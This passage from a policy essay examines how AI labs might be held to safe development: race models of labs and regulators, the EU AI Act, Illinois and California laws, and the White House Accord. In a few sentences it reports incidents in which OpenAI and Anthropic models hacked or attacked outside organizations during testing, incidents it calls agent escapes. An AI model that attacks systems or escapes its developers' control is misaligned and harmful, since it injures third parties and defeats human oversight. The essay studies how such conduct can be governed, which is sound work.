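Gan concludes that labs would not keep a voluntary pledge to go slowly. At the coordinated pace, a further month of delay removes only 0.25 per cent of danger, far less than the 8.3 per cent a racing lab would require to accept the delay, so every lab would speed up again. This is a good argument against pledges without sanctions, but Gan does not test a pledge that carries a penalty. His careful lab also keeps to its slow pace whatever its rivals do, unlike a signatory in Han and colleagues' model.

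How large would the penalty have to be? Gan doesn't calculate this, but the answer for small breaches follows from his payoff formula. Suppose all three labs have agreed to the coordinated pace and one of them finishes slightly early. For each month it gains, its expected stake rises by r because it is paid sooner and by κ(N − 1)π/N because its odds improve. The stake falls by V/N because of the added danger, and at the coordinated pace V equals r. The net gain is

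r + κ(N − 1)π/N − r/N,

which is 0.25 + 2.5 − 0.08, or about 2.7 per cent of the lab's final stake for each month gained. A sanction that reliably costs more than this removes the reason for a small breach.

The 2.7 per cent figure holds only for small changes of pace, because a lab far ahead of its rivals has little more to gain from extra speed. If a lab secretly raises its research share to 3.1 per cent, it arrives after about 37 months instead of 69, and by the same formula its expected stake is roughly 1.7 times what it would have been had the lab kept its word. To deter that, a sanction would have to take about 40 per cent of what the lab stood to win. That is far more than an ordinary fine, though perhaps not more than a loss of chips or customers.

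A legal rule doesn't solve this problem. Gan's common rule works because he assumes that every lab obeys it, but he accepts that a secret advance would still improve a lab's odds. A lab would gain exactly as much by secretly breaking the law as by secretly breaking a contract, so deterring it would take the same penalty in both cases.

A law can bind labs that would never sign a voluntary commitment. Gan's payoffs suggest that each of the three labs has an excellent reason to sign if one refusal would send everyone back to racing, because each lab's expected stake is about 3.3 times as large when all three keep to the coordinated pace as when all three race. But if the other two would slow down regardless, a lab does best by staying out and getting what a successful cheater would, 1.7 times its stake under coordination. The law matters in this second case because a common rule spares the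 careful labs from having to threaten a race they don't want.

By the same calculation, a single holdout facing two slow rivals is almost sure to win the prize, so it does best by spending only 3 to 5 per cent of its computing power on research. The chance of catastrophe then stays below 20 per cent, which is lower than one might expect, but every lab would prefer to be the holdout.

Rules can also begin as voluntary agreements and become compulsory later. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that banking supervision began by agreement among the banks and became binding by statute only later.

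### The binding rules that exist

The two most prominent recent laws, the EU's AI Act and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, contain nothing like Gan's common rule. Both apply to developers without their consent, but they cover risk assessment, disclosure and outside checks, and leave each lab free to choose how fast it develops AI.

In Gan's model, if a rule forced every lab to raise its safety research from 5 to 25 per cent of computing power, the labs would respond by raising capability research from 50 to 75 per cent, taking computing power away from their customers. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 54 per cent. If the labs also kept to a common pace, it would be about 4 per cent. Gan argues that writing the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 on controls and audits, into law would make its terms binding but would still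 let each lab set its own speed. The race model that Han and colleagues use doesn't separate safety effort from speed, because in it a developer that takes precautions automatically slows down.

Gan finds one other way to slow labs to the coordinated pace: all of them could publish every research finding immediately. No lab could then get ahead, and each would be fully exposed to the danger its work added to. He treats this as an ideal. In practice, labs publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read whatever is published.

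The AI Act has placed duties on general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, since August 2025. According to National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*, an amendment of July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk uses such as hiring until December 2027 or later. The amendment left the Act's core requirements unchanged. On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce the duties for general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model before release, restrict access to the market and impose fines (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

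*Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, lets the European Commission fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must find that the company intentionally or negligently broke the Act's substantive rules, ignored a request for information, gave a misleading answer or refused access to a model.

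The largest fine, 3 per cent of annual turnover, could not hold labs to a common pace. If a lab's final stake is worth ten times its annual turnover, the fine takes 0.3 per cent of that stake, and in Gan's scenario the lab would earn this back by arriving three or four days earlier. The comparison is a little unfair, since a fine for skipping a risk assessment has to outweigh only what the lab saved by skipping it. Shutting a model out of the EU market might hold labs to a common pace, because it would reduce the prize.

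Illinois relies more on outside checks. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the third state, after California and New York, to regulate large AI developers in this way (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Large developers must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, update it every year and report serious safety incidents. The law also protects employees who raise concerns, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

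According to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), the Illinois law adds independent verification, whereas earlier laws rely mostly on documents that developers write about themselves. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and from 1 January 2028 any frontier developer that earned more than $500 million in the previous year must hire an independent auditor annually. A company's first violation can cost it at most $1 million and a later one at most $3 million, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*, and only the state's Attorney General can seek these penalties. A $1 million penalty is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company just above the threshold.

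Even this law doesn't bind every developer equally. A lab with little revenue can avoid the audit, however capable its models are. Developers also write their own safety plans, so an auditor will probably spend much of the time checking whether a company followed its own rules.

### Enforcement up to December 2026

Illinois has had nothing to enforce yet, but the EU almost immediately faced a difficult case for its powers. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic then disclosed that its Claude models had attacked three organizations during testing.

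The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. One set covered security, testing by outside experts and the monitoring of models after release. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that another set went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

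On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the escapes. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing, as ECO reported in *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

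So a regulator can have the power to compel developers and still not know what they have done. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). In an open letter summarized in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), civil society groups and researchers argued that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what companies declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims, including claims about computing power. A common rule on pace would need that capacity, since the regulator would have to establish how much of a lab's computing power goes into research.

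By early December the Commission had not opened a formal case against either company. Unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* said it planned to do so that month or in January, while a spokesperson said it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers also dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act exempts some research activities, and the agents escaped during testing. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess the risks of internal research. If the exemption does apply, labs would be free of the Act's duties at a stage of development when their models have already attacked other organizations.

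## The case for pledges without penalties

Laws take time, and the audits that Illinois requires won't start until about eighteen months after the governor signed the law. The six companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 plan to have outside auditors by the end of December. If they do, a pledge without penalties will have brought in auditors after three months.

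Soft law, the usual name for written standards without legal force, is attractive partly because it is fast and partly because the people who write it know the technology. AI companies understand their systems in ways that regulators may not, as National Law Review points out, and a rule that spells out every technical safeguard can soon be out of date. A pledge can also be written in response to recent events. The Accord's request that companies make sure their models don't hack anything follows the escapes at OpenAI and Anthropic and a testing incident that Meta disclosed, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The Accord covers training as well as deployment, so it applies to unreleased models, which the EU's AI Act may not cover.

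Supporters also think that companies have their own reasons to keep such promises. A baker who advertises his shop as nut-free hardly needs the threat of a fine if one allergic reaction would drive away his customers. An AI company that causes a disaster could likewise lose its customers, its investors' money and perhaps its whole business.

Much of this supports flexible rules rather than rules without penalties. A law could require companies to have effective controls and independent tests but leave the technical details to them, and National Law Review suggests that the Accord could become the basis for one. A pledge's main advantages over such a law are that it's quicker and that companies may promise more when nobody can fine them for falling short.

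### What the companies signed

The Accord, subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", has one page of text and one of signatures, which President Trump posted on Truth Social. It was signed by Trump, four chief executives (Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Sundar Pichai of Google and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk for xAI. Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Jeff Bezos of Amazon, Lisa Su of AMD and two Palantir executives also attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

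The signatories begin by declaring that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the four layers of controls and audits that follow:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They should also prevent models from hacking.
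2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone above and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agree to meet regularly to set standards and accept that it may eventually make sense to turn the four layers into law.

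The Accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution". It sets no penalties and assigns no agency to check compliance, as National Law Review notes. Each company chooses and pays its own auditor, and the text doesn't specify what qualifications the auditor needs, what it should test or whether anyone outside the company will see the results. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

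### "Should" and "will"

The wording is weaker than many summaries suggest. The signatories say they "believe each company should implement" the four layers. *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, in Homeland Security News Wire, is a critique by someone who negotiated agreements for CFIUS, the committee that reviews foreign investment in the United States for security risks. The critic says any government lawyer would strike out "believe" and "should" because nobody could ever show that a company had violated a commitment worded that way. "Will" appears only near the end, where the companies promise to hold meetings.

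This is a fair reading of that sentence, but another sentence does make a promise. The signatories also call the controls and audits critical to a safe future and add that "each of our companies are committed to doing this". The promise is vague, but a company that never hired an auditor would have broken it. The September text sets no deadline for the controls and audits and no standard for how well they must be done.

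The companies agreed to deadlines when they met officials on 3 December. The White House's list of companies had SpaceX where the Accord had xAI. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to announce by then how they would implement the internal controls. They committed to minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. They also "will aim to" have a board committee meet by that date to review compliance.

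After nine weeks, the Accord had produced a timetable, and Reuters reported no completed audit. The timetable is still an improvement, because an outsider can check in January whether a company has hired an auditor, though it will be much harder to establish whether the auditor is any good.

### A defence that borrows a penalty

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, defends the Accord as a flexible alternative to licensing. It likes that companies can choose a specialist auditor without waiting for the government to approve one. Audits can find a weak process before it hurts anyone, and if something goes wrong, the records may help a court tell recklessness from a genuine accident.

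But part of this defence depends on a penalty. Cato's analysts suggest that the Federal Trade Commission could punish companies that break their public promises, which would make the Accord an enforced pledge. They also worry that the punishment is undefined. The government might fine a company or use export controls to keep its models off the market, and Cato thinks officials could abuse this choice because they would have little need to justify it. An undefined penalty may be worse for a company than a written one.

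Cato also objects that a new frontier lab that never signed could ignore the Accord until a court decided that it had become standard practice, and that smaller companies had no say in standards that might one day govern them. Opponents of regulation often warn that the government will end up protecting the largest companies from competition, but the largest companies can also write voluntary standards that suit themselves.

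The CFIUS critic's more basic objection is that nothing in the Accord changes the companies' commercial incentives to keep building more capable AI. That objection matters less if companies already have a commercial incentive to be careful, which raises the question of when they would.

### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh model two firms that care only about profit, with no government intervention. They published the paper in September 2026, after Amodei called for developers to slow down so that safety research could catch up, and the heads of several other American AI companies backed him.

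Each firm can change its speed at any time, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety, meaning research on controlling AI and society's readiness for it, advances at a fixed fraction of full speed. There is no danger until the more advanced firm's capability exceeds the safety threshold. After that, both firms face a risk of disaster, which may grow as that firm gets further ahead. A disaster ends both firms' profits forever. Slowing down doesn't immediately remove the danger, because models already past the threshold stay dangerous until safety catches up.

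A firm's profits rise as its own capability advances and fall as its rival's does. Fudenberg and Koh call developing at full speed "racing" and developing in step with safety "pacing".

Suppose that developing at full speed raises a firm's profits by 20 per cent a year, that its rival's full-speed development lowers them by 10 per cent a year, and that safety advances at half of full speed. Each firm's profits then grow by 10 per cent a year if both race, and by 5 per cent if both slow to the speed at which safety advances. Racing therefore adds 5 percentage points to each firm's annual growth, but it also brings the risk of losing everything.

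The table assumes that the yearly hazard is the same no matter how far the firms are past the threshold, and that firms discount future profits at 30 per cent a year. These figures have the same proportions as one of the paper's examples, but the yearly scale and the constant hazard are only illustrative. Payoffs are in years of current profit, for two firms that start level with each other and with safety.

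| Yearly hazard past the threshold | Both pace | Both race | What can last |
|---|---|---|---|
| **3%** | 4.0 | 4.3 | Racing |
| **8%** | 4.0 | 3.6 | Racing or pacing |
| **12%** | 4.0 | 3.1 | Pacing |

### Three ranges of hazard

At a hazard below 5 per cent, both firms do better if both race than if both pace, so only racing lasts. Whatever its rival does, a firm that races from the threshold faces no more danger than if both raced and earns at least as much, so it has no reason to keep an agreement to pace. If the firms also discount the future heavily enough, racing forever is the only possible outcome when they start level.

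Between 5 and 10 per cent, either outcome can last. Both firms would prefer to pace, but each does better by racing if its rival is certain to race.

When the hazard is above 10 per cent, a leading firm gains by slowing down even if its rival keeps racing. In the example, slowing to the pace of safety lowers the leader's growth by 10 percentage points, but the leader avoids the larger hazard for as long as it stays ahead. The rival's progress hurts the leader equally whether or not the leader slows down.

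In general, when the hazard is constant, the two boundaries are

(1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α,

where g is the speed of safety as a fraction of full speed, α is the rate at which a firm's own full-speed development raises its profits, and β is the rate at which its rival's lowers them. If the hazard grows with distance from the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh replace it with the constant hazard that would make racing worth the same.

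The middle range is (1 − g)β wide, so it exists only because each firm's progress hurts the other. Without that harm, firms would pace whenever pacing was better for both.

Faster safety progress lowers both boundaries. If safety advanced at 80 per cent of full speed instead of 50, the boundaries would fall from 5 and 10 per cent to 2 and 4 per cent, because firms would give up less growth by keeping to the pace of safety progress. Funding safety research can therefore make voluntary restraint easier to sustain and the technology safer.

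Faster-growing profits raise the boundaries. If every rate in the example except the hazard were ten times as high, firms would race at any hazard below 50 per cent a year. A hazard of 50 per cent a year gives about a 39 per cent chance of disaster in the first year. This result is worrying for a young industry whose profits may depend heavily on who has the best model.

### Why neither firm breaks away

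The strategy that supports pacing depends on the firms' positions. A firm that is behind races until it catches up. The leader either slows down at once or goes a chosen distance past the threshold and then pauses until safety or its rival catches up. When the firms are level, they race up to the threshold and then pace along it together. If they start slightly past it, they pause until safety catches up.

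Suppose that the hazard is 8 per cent and one of two pacing firms speeds up. Its rival sees this immediately and speeds up too, so the first firm never gains a lead and its payoff falls from 4.0 to 3.6. This gives both firms a reason to keep pacing, even without a signed agreement or a regulator to punish them.

Fudenberg and Koh show that this threat works under much more general assumptions about profits. As long as the hazard never exceeds the upper boundary, permanent pacing is possible if and only if each firm always prefers it to mutual racing. The threat is credible because a firm whose rival is racing does best by racing too. Committers in Han and colleagues' model make a similar threat to play UNSAFE, but they direct it at a rival that refuses to sign rather than one that speeds up.

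Retaliation works between Fudenberg and Koh's firms because they have no finish line, so a brief burst of speed earns only slightly higher profits and the rival can respond before the lead matters. The copying strategy failed in Han and colleagues' short race because one UNSAFE round was enough to win a prize worth far more than everything else. Restraint would be much harder to sustain if the first firm to reach some level of capability took most of the market, as in Gan's model.

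The model doesn't include pledges, but it suggests that one could help in the middle range, where each firm wants to pace if it expects the other to do the same. A public pledge could create that expectation, and neither firm would then have a reason to break the pledge. This is the best argument for pledges without penalties, but it applies to a pledge about speed, and the Accord doesn't ask anyone to slow down.

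### Where restraint breaks down

A pledge to pace is useless when the hazard is in the low range, because each firm would profit by breaking it. But the hazard is low only relative to the firms' profits. At 3 per cent a year, two firms that race past the threshold for a decade have about a 26 per cent chance of disaster, and in the model it is rational for them to take that risk. Pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms also counted harm to the public.

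The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model also know the hazard, whereas real executives have to act on a guess. If the true hazard were 8 per cent but both companies believed it was 3, they would not be afraid enough of disaster to hold back. They would race, and each would later wish that they had not.

The difficulty in the middle range is that racing is stable too. In one of the paper's examples, near the top of this range, a small leader tries pacing until its rival catches up and then resumes racing. This strategy is worth 0.3396 per unit of the leader's initial profit, compared with 0.3448 for racing from the start. The leader loses only about 1.5 per cent by trying, so a modest gain in reputation might be enough to persuade it to try pacing. But if the rival never slows down, the leader's restraint improves safety only temporarily.

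In a version of the model with hidden capabilities and a looser definition of equilibrium, firms can keep racing each other however high the hazard is. A leader can reduce the danger by slowing down, because its own capability sets the level of risk, but a firm exactly level with a racing rival can't, because the rival will pass the threshold anyway.

Whether firms pace themselves also depends on how far safety lags behind capabilities at the start. With the example's figures and a hazard of 8 per cent, two evenly matched firms would wait up to about a year for safety to catch up. If catching up would take longer, they would race on forever, because they would give up growth by waiting while their existing models remained dangerous. A pledge to pace may therefore come too late if companies make it only after capabilities are far ahead of safety.

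Companies that cooperate don't necessarily cooperate on safety. If a firm's own development raises its profits quickly enough (α greater than the discount rate plus the hazard), both firms can sometimes earn more by taking turns developing beyond the threshold than by pacing. Each firm tolerates its rival's dangerous advance because it expects to take its own turn later.

### When firms can hide their progress

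In the analysis so far, each firm sees its rival's progress immediately. In practice, a company may keep a new model to itself for months, so Fudenberg and Koh study a version in which a model becomes visible, and starts to affect profits and risk, only after a fixed delay.

A firm can now race in secret for the whole delay. By the time its rival notices and starts racing too, the cheater has a lead the rival can't close, and it earns higher profits until disaster strikes. If the hazard is low, pacing fails however short the delay is. If the hazard is high enough, pacing can last however long the delay is, because a firm prefers to keep pacing no matter what it later discovers about its rival. In the middle range, pacing lasts only if the delay is short enough.

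The less firms have to lose from a disaster, the shorter the delay must be, and the more closely they need to be able to watch each other. With the example's figures, pacing survives a delay of up to about three and a half years at a hazard of 8 per cent, but only about ten months at 6 per cent.

The delayed version also assumes that a hidden model is harmless until its developer deploys it. The incidents that led to the Accord's wording on hacking happened during testing, so unreleased models can do damage. Secret racing is therefore more dangerous than that version implies, but also less tempting, because the firm takes on the risk before it earns anything from the new model.

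Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress. An outside evaluator such as METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, could work inside each company and report on its unreleased models. Rivals would then respond much sooner to a firm that sped up. The Accord's auditor instead checks whether a company's controls work. It reports to a committee of the company's board, and the Accord doesn't require the company to share those reports with rivals.

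## The case for pledges that the law enforces

An enforced pledge lets developers write or choose their own safety terms, as the Accord does, but adds a legal penalty for breach.

The lawyer Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite described such a system in *Responsive Regulation* (1992) as enforced self-regulation. A company writes safety rules for its own business and submits them to a regulator, which can reject them as too weak. The company's own inspectors check that staff follow the rules, the regulator checks on the inspectors, and the state can punish the company for breaking the rules. For example, one baker might promise to keep nuts in a separate room, and another to bake with nuts only on Fridays. The local council would approve both plans and fine either baker for breaking his own plan.

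Such rules can fit each business closely, and a company can update them without waiting for a new law. But the regulator's approval matters as much as the penalty, because without it a baker might promise only to "take allergies seriously", and nobody could prove that he had broken such a vague promise.

### A market for regulators

Hadfield and Clark (2023) argue in *Regulatory Markets* that AI laws leave too much to the companies. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar, and Jack Clark works at Anthropic, one of the companies their proposal would regulate.

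Part of their complaint is that AI laws ask for systems that are "fair" or "robust" without giving a technical test for either. Under Canada's toy standards, by contrast, a doll's fabric fails if it catches fire within a second of touching a flame and the flame then travels 127 millimetres in seven seconds or less. Governments hope that standards bodies will supply similar tests for AI, but the main international standard for managing AI requires each business to set its own objectives and assess itself against them.

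Hadfield and Clark also think that elected governments, not standards bodies, should decide how much danger to accept in return for useful AI. Engineers could write safety standards for steam boilers because everyone agreed that boilers shouldn't explode, but people disagree about this tradeoff.

Under their proposal, the government sets the outcomes that companies must achieve, such as a reasonably low rate of accidents in self-driving cars. It licenses private regulators that can show they achieve those outcomes, and each company must hire one. The regulators compete for customers, which gives them a reason to invent cheaper and better tests. For example, a bank's regulator might build software that samples the bank's transactions automatically.

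Clark and Hadfield's original proposal, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), argues that regulatory markets differ from self-regulation because the government decides what companies must achieve. Regulatory markets aren't voluntary commitments either, because a company can choose its regulator but can't refuse to have one.

### How to pay a private regulator

Companies would presumably rather hire a lenient regulator than a strict one. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both eyes open*, used the race model to ask how a government could pay private regulators to do good work anyway.

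Each regulator decides whether to invest in good tests. Good tests cost the regulator 1 and catch an unsafe company 60 per cent of the time, while poor tests cost nothing extra and catch none. A caught company has to slow to half the speed of a safe one. Companies can see how good their regulator is before they choose between SAFE and UNSAFE.

With the usual speed advantage of 1.5 and a risk of 0.6, a company does better by playing SAFE under a good regulator and UNSAFE under a poor one, whatever its rival does. By the paper's formulas, a company with a good regulator averages 49 from SAFE and 44 from UNSAFE against a SAFE rival, and 39 and 19 against an UNSAFE rival. With a poor regulator, it averages 49 from SAFE and 60 from UNSAFE against a SAFE rival, and −1 and 30 against an UNSAFE rival. (The printed payoff table omits the speed advantage from one term. These figures restore it, as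 the paper's zone boundaries require.)

At this level of risk, tests would need to catch only about 40 per cent of unsafe companies to make SAFE risk-dominant. Near the bottom of the dilemma zone, where companies gain more by skipping safety, tests would need to catch about 62 per cent.

Bova and colleagues compare two ways to pay for these tests. Under a bounty, the government pays only regulators that catch an unsafe company. Under "vigilant incentives", the government pays every regulator but takes the money back from any that lets an unsafe company through. The table shows what a regulator earns per company, after the cost of good tests, when the government offers a payment of 1.2.

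| What companies do | Bounty, good tests | Bounty, poor tests | Vigilant pay, good tests | Vigilant pay, poor tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always play SAFE** | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| **Always play UNSAFE** | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| **Play SAFE only if tests are good** | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The bounty fails because good tests deter the behaviour that regulators are paid to catch. If companies are careful whenever their regulator is good, a good regulator never catches anyone and never recovers its costs. Regulators then stop investing, and companies go back to cutting corners. A bigger bounty wouldn't help, because a regulator that catches nobody still earns nothing. Bova and colleagues expect regulators that have stopped investing to overlook new risks, much as credit rating agencies did before the financial crisis of 2007–08.

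The simulation makes bounties look slightly worse than they need to, because it sets the bounty at 1.2. A regulator that catches 60 per cent of unsafe companies then earns only 0.72, which doesn't cover the cost of good tests even when every company is UNSAFE. A bounty above about 1.67 would attract good regulators to a market full of unsafe companies, though they would have no reason to stay once those companies reformed.

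Vigilant pay works because it rewards a regulator when there are no unsafe companies to catch. It only has to exceed the extra cost of good tests, which is 1 in the model. But if companies become careful whatever their regulator does, a regulator earns 1.2 with poor tests and only 0.2 with good ones. Regulators then save money by using poor tests, and some companies take advantage. Even in the dilemma zone, some simulated regulators therefore keep using poor tests and some companies remain unsafe.

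Paying regulators much more would keep more of them vigilant, but it would also bring back over-regulation. When all its companies are UNSAFE, a regulator keeps its pay only if it catches both competitors in a race, which happens 36 per cent of the time. Once the pay exceeds about 2.8, good tests are worthwhile even at those odds, so regulators would also slow companies down in the low-risk zone.

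### What the government still has to know

Bova and colleagues compare this market with a government regulator that always catches 60 per cent of unsafe companies. Unlike the market, the government regulator eliminates unsafe behaviour throughout the dilemma zone. But it also punishes companies in the low-risk zone, where most private regulators would have stopped investing. Bova and colleagues conclude that a market works better when nobody knows how risky a technology is.

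That conclusion depends on which risks are plausible. The paper's expected welfare calculation treats every risk from 0 to 1 and every speed advantage from 1 to 5 as equally likely. By the boundary formulas, about 60 per cent of those combinations fall in the low-risk zone and only 27 per cent in the dilemma zone. Even the disaster risk of around 50 per cent and fourfold speed advantage assumed in an illustration about language models count as low-risk. Bova and colleagues find that if disasters also do enough harm to the public, over-regulation stops being an important concern. The market then loses much of its advantage over direct regulation.

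Vigilant pay also requires the government to find out when a regulator has missed something. In the model, it always does. If it discovers only a share m of the misses, a poor regulator keeps its pay the rest of the time, and good tests are worthwhile only if the pay exceeds 1/m. The pay must then exceed 2 if the government discovers half of all misses and 10 if it discovers one in ten, compared with 1 if it discovers them all. Bova and colleagues accept that the government needs strong monitoring of its own. It therefore still has to understand AI, even if private regulators do most of the testing.

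The market may also need more AI companies than there are at the frontier. The simulations use 50 regulators and 50 AI companies. *Both eyes open* (Bova, 2024), the journal version of the paper, reports that cutting the regulators to about 10 made no difference, but cutting the AI companies to about 10 weakened the benefits.

Bova and colleagues suggest combining the market with the voluntary safety commitments that Han and colleagues proposed. Private regulators could check whether signatories keep their promises. Better detection would make the promises more believable and let the government keep its payments modest. But an agreement between companies doesn't account for harm to everyone else, so they would still have the government set targets for all the companies.

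### The legal routes that exist

No government has created a regulatory market for frontier AI, but several laws let developers write or choose some of their own safety terms.

| Route | Who it covers | What the developer must do | Who checks | What a breach costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SB 53 (California)** | Every large frontier developer | Follow its own published safety framework | The Attorney General | Up to $1 million per violation |
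| **SB 813 and AB 1405 (California)** | Any developer that wants an audit | Nothing new | Private auditors | Nothing for the developer, but an auditor can lose its status |
| **EU Code of Practice** | Any provider of general-purpose models that signs | Meet the AI Act's duties in the way the code describes | The EU's AI Office | Fines under the AI Act |
| **Section 5 of the FTC Act (US)** | Nearly any company that makes public claims | Avoid deceiving consumers | The Federal Trade Commission | Usually an order first, then penalties for violating it |

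### California's self-written rules

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than a set amount of computing power. According to the legislative summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), each developer must write, publish and comply with a framework for its frontier models.

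The framework has to explain how the developer judges whether a model could cause a catastrophe and what the developer will do about that risk. The developer chooses the thresholds and safeguards, and can change them as long as it publishes the new version with its reasons. SB 53 therefore includes the penalty from Ayres and Braithwaite's system but not the approval, since no regulator has to accept the framework before it takes effect.

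SB 53 requires large developers to have a framework, though each developer writes its own. The law doesn't require an outside audit, and the Attorney General has to rely largely on incident reports, whistleblowers and what developers publish about themselves. As of early December 2026, California doesn't appear to have fined anyone under the law.

### California's optional auditors

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 in September 2026. ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework* describes SB 813 as adding independent evaluation to the duties in SB 53, but the evaluation is voluntary for developers.

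The enacted text, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to set criteria by January 2028 for "independent verification organizations", which are auditors that have shown the agency they can assess AI risks. Under the law, no developer has to hire one to build or release a model. The office of Senator McNerney, the law's author, calls it a voluntary framework.

The developer gets little in return. If someone sues in California over harm caused by an AI system, the developer's having had an audit that met the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This partly answers the Cato Institute's question about the Accord, which was whether a good audit would protect a company from legal action.

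Earlier drafts offered developers much more. In one, certification by an approved private body was a defence against claims for injury or property damage. A later draft weakened this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could try to rebut. The approved bodies could also withdraw certification from a model that no longer met their requirements. This scheme would have been closer to a regulatory market, with developers joining to gain protection from lawsuits.

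The protection was a serious danger because a developer could have bought a lenient certificate and used it as a defense against claims by people its model hurt. But dropping it removed the main reason to volunteer. A developer might still want an audit to reassure customers or insurers, but it could get one without SB 813.

The enacted law also narrows what an audit covers. According to a summary by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier draft included assessments against an "advanced safety standard". The final definition covers only the internal controls that a developer needs to comply with state law. As in Illinois, an auditor could therefore end up checking a developer against its own promises.

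AB 1405 regulates the auditors. From January 2029, they must be on a state register to sell this kind of audit in California. Auditors can't review their own work or have a financial interest in the company beyond a reasonable fee. They can't assign staff who worked for the company in the previous 12 months in a role that mattered to the audit. Each report must describe what the auditor didn't assess and where it lacked access. An auditor that breaks these rules can lose its registration, and the agency can refer it to the Attorney General. Licensed accountants follow their own profession's rules instead.

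AB 1405 supplies much of what National Law Review found missing from the Accord's terms on auditors, but only for audits of compliance with state law, and not until more than two years after the Accord.

### The EU's Code of Practice

Independent experts drafted the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright and safety, and the safety chapter applies only to the most capable models. A company can sign part of the code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

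A signatory to that chapter writes a safety framework that defines levels of risk and states which ones the signatory will accept. It gives the framework to the AI Office and reports on each model around the time of release. The code specifies much more of the procedure than SB 53 does, but it still leaves the developer a lot of discretion in setting its own limits.

Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that refuses still has to comply with the AI Act and must show the Commission some other way that it does. A signatory has a clearer way to demonstrate compliance because it can use the code. The Commission also has to take the signatory's commitments into account when it sets a fine.

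This makes a refusal to sign much safer for the public than in Han and colleagues' model, where a developer that doesn't sign can play UNSAFE without a penalty. It also makes a signature weaker evidence that a developer cares about safety, because even one with no interest in safety may sign to avoid legal uncertainty.

### Broken promises as deception

In the United States, a company can create a legal duty by making a claim in public. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids deceptive business practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. This route is the most voluntary of the four, because Section 5 does not require a company to promise anything about safety.

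Specific promises are the easiest to enforce by law. If a company that signed the Accord announced that it had hired its outside auditor when it hadn't, the FTC would have a fairly simple case. The FTC would struggle to prove that a company had misled the public by calling its controls "robust".

Deception law also protects consumers, but an AI disaster may hurt people who were never customers. If an escaped model attacks a hospital's computers, the hospital did not choose the developer's product because of its safety promises. The FTC would have to show that those promises mattered to the people who did choose it. Section 5 also forbids unfair practices, which can cover serious harm even when no promise was broken, but a case based on unfairness would not enforce a pledge.

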